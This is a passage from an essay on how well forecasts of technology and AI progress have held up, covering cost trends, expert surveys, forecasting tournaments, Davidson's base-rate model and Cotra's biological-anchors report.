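The actual date should fall within the typical error of the forecast date about two-thirds of the time. Farmer and Lafond found that a good year tends to follow a good year, so yearly ups and downs cancel out less than the simple formula assumes. Allowing for this makes the typical error about a third larger. They tested the corrected formula on 53 technologies, and it described the real forecast errors well.

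Fast trends are easier to date than slow ones because the same error in predicted progress shifts the date by fewer years. This helps explain why the hardware forecasts of the 1990s were so accurate. It also means that little of the uncertainty in Moravec's method came from the trend. At 40% a year, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by about 17 years, roughly eight times the error from extrapolating the trend twenty years ahead.

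The 53 technologies are not a random sample, because economists have long cost records for products that companies kept making and few for those they abandoned. More importantly, a technology has no cost record before it exists, so nobody in 1901 could plot the price of a powered airplane. A cost trend can show when an existing technology will become cheap enough, but a breakthrough usually means that something works for the first time.

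### Effort and insight

Armstrong and Sotala divide the work needed to achieve a predicted advance into "grind" and "insight". Grind takes hard work and money, and people can predict fairly well how long it will take. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take, as long as they are not working on it themselves. Video games involve plenty of creative work and usually come out late, but their announced release dates are rarely absurd. Moore's law is the extreme case of predictable grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to steady growth.

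One suggested way to check how robust a trend like Moore's law is would be to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the trend would have continued. Moore's law seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe, and removing any one engineer would hardly change it. An insight, by contrast, may depend on one person having read the right paper in a particular year.

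Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster could show that the goal needs nothing else. They thought people who hoped to build AI by scanning and simulating a brain were among the few who had made that case convincingly. People who argued directly from Moore's law to human-level AI had usually not made it.

Predicting when an insight will come is even harder when nobody knows what the insight is or how many are missing. Suppose each of five ideas has a 2% chance of turning up in a given year. The average wait is about ten years if any one of them would be enough for AI, but about 114 years if AI needs all five. In 2001 an expert could have defended either assumption, and no measurement could have shown which was right.

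### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose arrival nobody can predict. This conjecture, made in 1859, concerns the zeros of a particular function, which control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. They wrote that mathematicians seldom predict when major problems will be solved, and that the age of this one suggested it would not be solved soon.

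In a lecture around 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert predicted when three problems that look simple but are very hard would be solved. *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider* (Cosgrave, 2005) quotes the story from Constance Reid's biography of him. Hilbert hoped to live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, because there had been much recent progress. He said that Fermat's Last Theorem needed entirely new methods, but that perhaps the youngest people in the room would see it solved. The third problem was to show that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He said that nobody present would live to see that.

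The third problem was solved about ten years later. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved until 2026. One of the best mathematicians alive had put the three in reverse order. Three problems have only six possible orders, so this could easily be bad luck, and people retell the story because he was wrong. But he had sensibly judged by recent progress, which turned out to be a poor guide to how much work was left.

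Numerical forecasts exist from shortly before the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In late 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance. The same page showed median dates from related questions, which were December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis (21 forecasters) and September 2031 for the next Millennium problem of any kind (61 forecasters). The middle half of the distribution for the next problem ran from October 2028 to February 2036.

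OpenAI's model settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported. That was two years before the start of the middle half of predicted dates. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 33 years before the median predicted date.

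The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

Even in August, a proof did not look near. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of the zeros known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the problem "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may well have been right about the August result, but a proof followed about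 three months later.

Not every forecast missed. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This allowed for what happened, though it left a 40% chance of a wait of more than fourteen years. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but that question was much stricter because it required an AI working on its own and publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

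Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could have predicted the date by studying the problem. A forecaster could have done better by watching the tools, because AI was improving quickly at mathematics in 2025. That improvement came largely from grind, in the form of money, computing power and many engineers. Alpöge supplied a central idea and Claude developed it at a speed no person could match. If AI can turn grind into insight in this way, the two are less distinct than they looked in 2012, and at least some insights become easier to date, though it is too soon to say how many.

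### Flight, atomic energy and fusion

People who argue that breakthroughs surprise everyone usually begin with Wilbur Wright. In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wright admitted telling his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". They flew in December 1903. He had made the remark after a season with a glider that lifted much less than they had calculated. Wright took the shortfall as a sign of how hard flight was, but that winter the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested about two hundred wing shapes, and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong.

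In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942. Rutherford's remark is a weaker example than Wright's because it gave no date. It was also correct about the method then in use, firing particles at atoms one at a time, which took far more energy than it released.

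Fusion power has taken longer than predicted, and no power station runs on it yet. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner "within the next two decades". An American laboratory got a little fusion from a controlled device in 1958, so his prediction could generously be counted as correct, but Bhabha was thinking of power for the world's industry. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California produced 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

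Some of the fusion dates, like the Singularity Institute's date for AI, depended on funding. In 1976, American planners drew up several schedules for a demonstration reactor. With the most funding it would run by 1990, and with the least it would never run. Congress then provided less than the lowest schedule assumed, so nobody can say whether the 1990 date was realistic.

One date that was too late, one dismissal with no date and one date that was too early don't show which kind of error is more common. Muehlhauser complains that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible list forecasts that look prescient, and writers who think it is impossible list famous failures. Anyone could make early dates look more common by adding flying cars and cities on the Moon. The cases do show that people close to the work can misjudge the date. Wright thought flight was fifty years away when he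 was two years from achieving it, and the Singularity Institute expected to finish its machine within ten years but never began to build it.

### Counting the years of failure

A forecaster who has no trend to extend and doesn't know what idea is missing can still measure how long people have tried and failed. Hisano and Sornette (2012) did this for mathematics in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, using dates for 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, 60 of them settled and 84 still open. The simplest model that fitted gave each open conjecture about a 1% chance of being settled each year, or an average wait of 100 years.

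They did not put much trust in it, because the number of mathematicians had grown with the world's population and the list probably left out many conjectures that were settled within a few decades and so never became famous. Their best guess was a 41% chance that the P versus NP problem, which is still open, would be solved by 2024. *New Scientist* had estimated about 50%, based on only 18 problems, all of them solved.

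The 41% looks like a mistake. A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But the problem was still unsolved in 2012, and at the same rate, the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve years is only about 11%. A little growth in the number of mathematicians would raise that, but not to anywhere near 41%.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy applied the idea to AI in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. He asked what someone should believe who knew only when research on general AI had begun and that it had not yet succeeded. His formula is

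chance of success in the next year = 1 ÷ (n + 1/p)

where n is the number of years of failure so far and p is the chance the forecaster would have given the first year. Every failure lowers the estimate a little, because it is evidence that the problem is hard. The smaller p is, the less each failure matters, since the forecaster expected it anyway.

If research began in 1956 with the Dartmouth workshop, there had been 44 years of failure by the start of 2000. With p = 1/2, the chance of success in 2000 is 1 ÷ 46, or about 2.2%. The chance of success within k years is k ÷ (n + 1/p + k − 1). For the ten years from 2000 to 2009, that is 10 ÷ 55, or 18%.

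| First-year chance | Arrival in 2000 to 2009, seen from the start of 2000 | Arrival in 2008 to 2010, seen from the start of 2001 | Arrival in 2005 to 2020, seen from the start of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 18% | 4.6% | 22% |
| 1/100 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| 1/300 | 2.8% | 0.8% | 4.3% |

A first-year chance of 1/2 is hard to defend, because it implies that ten men at a summer workshop had even odds of building human-level AI within the year. Davidson preferred about 1/300, after looking at how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded.

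In 2001 Yudkowsky put a 90% probability on AI arriving between 2005 and 2020. Moving from 9.5% to 90% requires evidence about 85 times as likely if AI was coming in that period as if it was not. Even starting from the most generous row, the ratio has to be about 30. A working prototype might have provided such evidence. The institute had an untested design, and untested designs for AI had been common since the 1950s, so one was nearly as likely to appear if AI was far off as if it was close. The base rate justified mentioning 2008 or 2010 as a possibility, but not calling either year probable.

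One objection is that a year of failure in 1957 is much weaker evidence than a year of failure in 1999, because a few dozen people worked on AI in the late 1950s and many thousands did by the 2000s. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly advises following trends in many inputs for technology in general, instead of only the number of years that have passed.

Davidson answered by changing what counts as an attempt. In one version, each attempt is a 1% increase in the total research effort spent on AI so far. If the total grows by 5% in a year, that year counts as about five attempts, and if it grows by 20%, about eighteen. He based another version on the computing power used to develop AI. Counting by percentages assumes that progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so that each doubling of the total has a similar chance of being enough. If every researcher's year counted equally, a fast-growing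 field would always seem close to success, because most of the work ever done would be recent.

Counting attempts instead of years matters most when growth in effort speeds up. With steady growth, each year contains the same number of attempts, so the results are much like those from counting years. The change therefore does little to support the 2008 date, since nothing in 2001 suggested that effort was about to multiply. It made more difference for the period after 2020. Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036 rose from about 4% when he counted years to a central estimate of about 8%, and other plausible assumptions gave 1% to 18%.

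Those figures look low in December 2026, when informed people dispute whether AGI has already arrived. Davidson meant them as a starting point for someone who ignored nearly everything known about AI. That can leave out a lot, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. With 167 years of failure and a first-year chance of 1/100, the formula gives about a 0.4% chance of a proof in 2026 and a median date of 2291. But all those failures happened before anyone had an AI that could do research in number theory, so they were very little evidence of what would happen once someone did.

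## 2005 to 2026: surveys, tournaments and forecasts that came out too late

Davidson's formula leaves out almost everything that researchers know about AI. The simplest way to use that knowledge is to ask them. In a survey, everyone answers the same question, including people who would never have published a date. From about 2005, surveys and forecasting contests gradually replaced individual futurists as the usual source of dates. These methods also had problems, and many of their dates for particular achievements have turned out to be too late.

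### The first polls

The early polls were small, and the results depended heavily on who took part. In a 2005 poll listed by AI Impacts, 26 technologists expected human-level AI in 2085. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported several others in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people estimated when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% chose "more than 50 years" while another 41% chose "never". In 2009, 21 people at a conference on general AI gave a median of 2045 for a machine capable of Nobel-level research. In 2011, 35 people at another conference gave 2050 for human-level AI.

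Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that matches an ordinary person in most professions. Muehlhauser later borrowed this definition. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have made people think of a particular camp. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science.

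| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

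Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only the 29 most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey were leading experts. The largest group came from conferences on general AI, and its members were the most likely to reply and the most optimistic. The objection matters for the overall median of 2040, since the other three groups gave 2048 or later. It doesn't affect the most cited authors' median of 2050, which is the figure people usually quote. But 71 of the 100 most cited authors surveyed did not answer. According to Muehlhauser, Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of them again and got two replies, both with earlier dates than the group's average. Two replies are too few to show whether most of those who didn't answer disagreed with those who did.

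The median date for a 90% chance, 2075, also looks earlier than it should, because Müller and Bostrom left out the 16.5% of respondents who answered "never" to that question. Those answers should count as later than any year, which would move the median past 2075.

The same respondents picked one or more research approaches that might contribute most. Cognitive science was the most popular, chosen by 48%. Artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together produced the language models of the 2020s, were each chosen by between 35% and 40%. So the respondents did not strongly agree on how AI would arrive, which is a reason to doubt that they knew much about when it would arrive.

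### Tasks and occupations

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led three much larger surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, which was sent in 2016 to all 1,634 authors at two leading machine learning conferences and drew 352 replies, or 21%. The respondents resembled the non-respondents in seniority and country of origin, so any large bias would have to come from something the team did not measure. About 740 people, or 17%, answered the second survey in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which surveyed 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals in the autumn of 2023.

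Their milestone was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" without help. Other respondents instead estimated when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
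| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The date forecast for machines to beat people at every occupation was at least 69 years later, every time, than the date for every task. It should be no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every occupation.

Grace and her colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggested several causes. People asked about occupations first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and these concrete cases may have made automation seem harder. They may also have imagined employers replacing workers, although the instructions said to consider only what was feasible. In the 2016 survey, the estimates for automating the job of AI researcher were especially late, at 80 to 124 years depending on where respondents had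 studied. The overall estimate for machines doing every task, including AI research, was 45 years.

A smaller difference in wording also changed the dates. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and the other half gave the chance for fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but in 2023 the median wait for all tasks was 17 years with the first and 34 with the second. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two forms equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

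These effects make any single date from the surveys close to arbitrary. Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed the same. The date for all tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, even the form of the question that drew later answers gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

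In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a panel of experts three descriptions of AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and asked what share of the panel would pick each one in 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. This was a mistake, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

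### Scoring the milestones

Nobody can yet score the predictions of when AI will be able to do all tasks. But the 2016 respondents also predicted dates for 32 narrower achievements. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared those dates with events and counted six predictions that were too early and six that were too late. He found the respondents' accuracy astonishing, particularly on high-school history essays, which they had expected AI to write in 2023.

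That praise is a little too generous, because the survey's published figure for essays was 2026. Alexander combined the answers differently, and the choice of method can change the dates a lot. For an AI that writes a bestselling novel, the 2016 answers produce 2046 in Alexander's table, 2049 in the original paper and 2059 in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which describes a 2019 follow-up survey. Respondents to the follow-up gave 2034.

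The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine of the achievements had happened by the time Alexander checked, all earlier than expected, and eight so early that the respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Some had happened before the survey. An AI beat professional poker players in 2019, but the median answer three years later was that this would take until 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. That can't explain their forecasts for the five achievements that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

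| Achievement | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
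| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The Putnam date is November 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 points out of 120 on the previous year's contest. The best human score was 90.

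Alexander's explanation is that people answer with a length of time that suits how hard a task sounds, whatever the year of the survey. An easy-sounding task gets three years, a medium one five to ten, and a hard one fifty. In 2016, five to ten years was about right for many language tasks, but by 2022 it was far too long. Over those six years the typical expected date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if people had kept giving the same length of time. The Putnam contest was an exception, as its expected date moved more than twenty years earlier. Respondents were also poor at predicting which achievements would come first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

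The 2023 survey has already produced a much larger error. Its respondents expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. AI solved two of them in 2026, one with a mathematician supplying a central idea. The survey's date for machines that do every task better than people was 2047, three years before its date for the mathematical problem. The two dates suggest that few respondents had compared their answers, although they don't strictly contradict each other, since people had not solved most of those problems either.

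### Contests with scores and prizes

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, so practiced forecasters might do better. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, arranged a forecasting contest on two benchmarks, fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH contains problems from high-school math competitions. Many participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

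| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper reviewed the contest for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023. They noted that Steinhardt's own expectations had been even lower, though he thought they were higher than those of most of his colleagues.

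The people who built MATH had given a sensible reason for caution. Scores were rising very slowly as models got bigger, so they concluded that progress would need better algorithms. Google's Minerva, which scored 50%, did use better methods. Google trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its reasoning, and had it answer each problem many times, then took the most common answer. The forecasters were roughly right about the trend they could measure, but they underestimated the chance that improvements would break it.

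Steinhardt did better on his second attempt. The actual MATH score for July 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had put a 41% chance on a lower score. The MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile. A good forecaster's results should usually fall near the middle. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the contest's other forecasters guessed too low again.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with superforecasters and AI specialists. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and the specialists 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Both groups had debated at length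 and tried to persuade each other, so haste is not a good explanation for their errors.

Both groups also underestimated training costs. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million, but OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

In a broader contest, forecasters erred in both directions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for Metaculus, with prizes, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each result fell within the forecast distribution. Across all 69 questions, results landed in the upper half about as often as in the lower, as they should if forecasters have no bias. But the forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing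 power and the number of research papers, and the two errors cancelled out.

Prieto had doubts about the interpretation that AI was improving faster than expected on tests while its effects on the world lagged. The computing questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI work. The number of papers over six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT had much effect. The benchmark result is better supported than the rest of the finding because it agrees with the results of Steinhardt's contest.

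Forecasts of AI's commercial effects have since been too low as well. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews cites predictions that Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 for the following year. The predictions were very accurate overall, and their main error was to greatly underestimate how much AI companies would earn. Matthews, who wrote a skeptical article about AI risk in 2015 and now calls it a mistake, concludes that he should trust this community more. His conclusion is fair for forecasts a year or two ahead. But he picked forecasters already known to have done well, and he concedes that the Extropians, from whom much of the community descends, did badly.

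Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, is a more recent example of fast progress on a test meant to be hard. When it was published in early 2025, the best model scored 8%, and the paper said models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of the year. The best systems with tools were close to that by then. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but that model could use tools such as web search, so comparing it with the original 8% somewhat overstates the progress.

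### Two cautious records

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a table of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Brooks (2019) explains that such a prediction is correct if the year arrives and the event has not already happened.

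Brooks was right about a lot that the industry got wrong. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. He had also predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot carrying a package from a van into a house before 2025, and that robots would not help elderly people in and out of bed, among other tasks, before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from August 2026, he could find no plausible demonstration of the first and nothing close to the second. He now thinks he was too optimistic about both.

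Brooks's most doubtful case is a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off anywhere within part of a large American city. He expected this no earlier than 2032. By the start of 2025, eight years ahead of that date, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". He does not count it as a miss, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck and the cars do not always stop where he wants. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic signals for staff to confirm what to do, and blocked intersections.

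The remote staff are a real difference from what companies had promised. But Brooks is less strict about another of his predictions, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. For that one he now accepts cars with remote help, and says he will still be right because Waymo would have to go from about ten cities in 2026 to fifty in 2027. If remote help is acceptable there, the San Francisco service comes close to proving his 2032 prediction wrong.

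The scoring also favors caution. A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens before it, so it remains correct even if the event never happens. A list with 2050 beside every entry would have scored very well by 2026. His few predictions with a latest date are a better test, and one was impressively accurate. He expected a new "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, based on ideas already published. Language models fit this well, though he says he had no idea it would be them.

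Muehlhauser was cautious in a different way. In October 2015 he gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years, or 2025 to 2135, which is so wide that it could hardly be wrong. He also said he was confident that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years, and by his own job-based test he was right. One reason he gave was that nobody was close to solving several problems he thought such an AI would have to overcome, such as planning at several levels and long-term memory.

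The upper end of his range looks weaker. The range left out 30% of the probability. If he was confident that ten years was too soon, most of that 30% must have fallen after 2135, so he gave perhaps a one-in-four chance of a wait of more than 120 years. Few informed people would give that much in 2026. He had no evidence in 2015 that would have justified a narrow range, but his wide one allowed much more for slow progress than for fast progress.

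### Opinion in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as the human worker. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did.

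The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen this century and, assuming it does, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These years leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With the median expert's numbers, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, in about 2057.

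One of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 had almost come true before the survey closed. The panelists estimated the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

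Anthropic's staff expect faster AI progress than the US public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff also think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work, compared with 5% of US workers. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today.

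The staff have seen more of the technology at work, but they also chose to join a company whose business depends on it. Their answers have the same problem as those of the AGI researchers in the older collections: nobody can tell how much they reflect knowledge and how much they reflect who chooses to work in the field. The staff's predictions can at least be checked soon, since 2030 is about four years away.

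### Why test scores run ahead of broad milestones

A benchmark measures one kind of work, while a milestone such as "every occupation" is met only when AI can do every job. On a strict definition, a single job is likewise automated only when AI can do all of its tasks. If a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, and AI makes nine of them ten times faster but can't help with the tenth, the work takes 1.9 hours instead of ten, but the employer still needs a person.

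Benchmarks also tend to use questions with short answers that a computer can check, which makes them convenient for training as well as testing. Their designers usually pick problems just beyond what current models can do, so a new benchmark is often closer to being solved than its low first score suggests. Much ordinary work, such as managing a department for a year, can't be marked quickly and wasn't chosen to be just beyond current models.

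Even a direct measurement of AI's ability to do AI research leaves room for disagreement about its effects. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen if AI reached certain levels of that ability. METR reports significant disagreement about whether automated research would transform the economy.

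Someone can accept that benchmark forecasts have been too low since 2021 and still expect broad milestones to take decades. The errors are weaker evidence against that view if they were likely even with the milestones decades away. For example, suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, one that AI will be able to do all non-physical jobs by 2035 and the other that this will take until 2060. If benchmark scores had a 90% chance of beating the forecasts under the first hypothesis and a 60% chance under the second, the errors raise the probability of the first from 50% to only 60%. An AI that did a varied office job for a year without supervision would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of such an AI appearing by now were 50% under the first hypothesis and 5% under the second, its appearance would raise the probability of the first from 50% to 91%.

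Five of the nine early achievements in the 2022 survey share one cause, ChatGPT, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The errors also went in both directions. Planned Obsolescence points out that even in the 2016 survey, progress came sooner than expected in language but later in games and robotics. Making every date earlier would have worsened the forecasts about laundry and self-driving cars.

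But the institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so slow progress in robotics is no reason to expect AGI late. The institute's median of 2050 must rest on the difficulty of the hardest office jobs, cost and reliability, and how long most of the panel takes to agree. Several of those jobs involve mathematics, programming and answering questions, the areas where forecasters have most often predicted dates that were too late. Those errors are therefore stronger evidence against 2050 for AGI than against a late date for household robots.

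## 2020 to 2026: models built on training compute and task length

From 2020, some forecasters published models that showed the reasoning behind their dates, which survey answers usually leave out. Anyone who doubted a number in a model could change it and see how far the date moved. In September 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, Cotra released the best known of these models in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

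Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a mind, whereas Moravec had based his dates on the computing power needed to run one. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is vaguer than human-level AI, but a program that could do most remote professional work would probably qualify.

### The biological anchors

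Cotra considered six possible amounts of computation, which she called anchors because they start from facts about biology. The simplest is the lifetime anchor. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 32-year-old, who has lived about a billion seconds, has used about 10²⁴ operations to learn everything they know. By 2020, GPT-3 had been trained with almost a third of that amount and was far below human level. Cotra assumed that machines learn less efficiently than children, so she raised the figure to about 10²⁷.

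The evolution anchor requires the most computation. It is the total done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their relatives, at about 10²⁵ operations a second for a billion years.

Three anchors in between assume an artificial neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. They differ in the horizon, Cotra's term for how long the network must act before its performance can be judged. A next-word prediction can be judged at once, while running a company might take a year to judge. The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

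| Anchor | Typical requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback within about 12 days | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. She also spread each requirement over several powers of ten.

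She then projected when somebody could afford each amount. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and would buy twice as many every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. A run becomes possible when

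money spent × operations per dollar × gain from algorithms ≥ operations required

If algorithms halve the computation required every three years, they are 128 times better in 2041 than in 2020. If the largest training run that year costs $256 billion and a dollar buys 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, the run is equivalent to 1.1 × 10³³ operations with 2020 algorithms, just enough for the middle network in the table. Cotra's median was later, about 2052, largely because she put a combined 35% probability on the two largest requirements and on none of the anchors being enough. She gave transformative AI about a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

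In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. One reason was that she now thought a less capable AI would be enough to transform the world. It would only need to be able to automate AI research, and it could learn to do that mostly from tasks with quick feedback.

### Yudkowsky's objection

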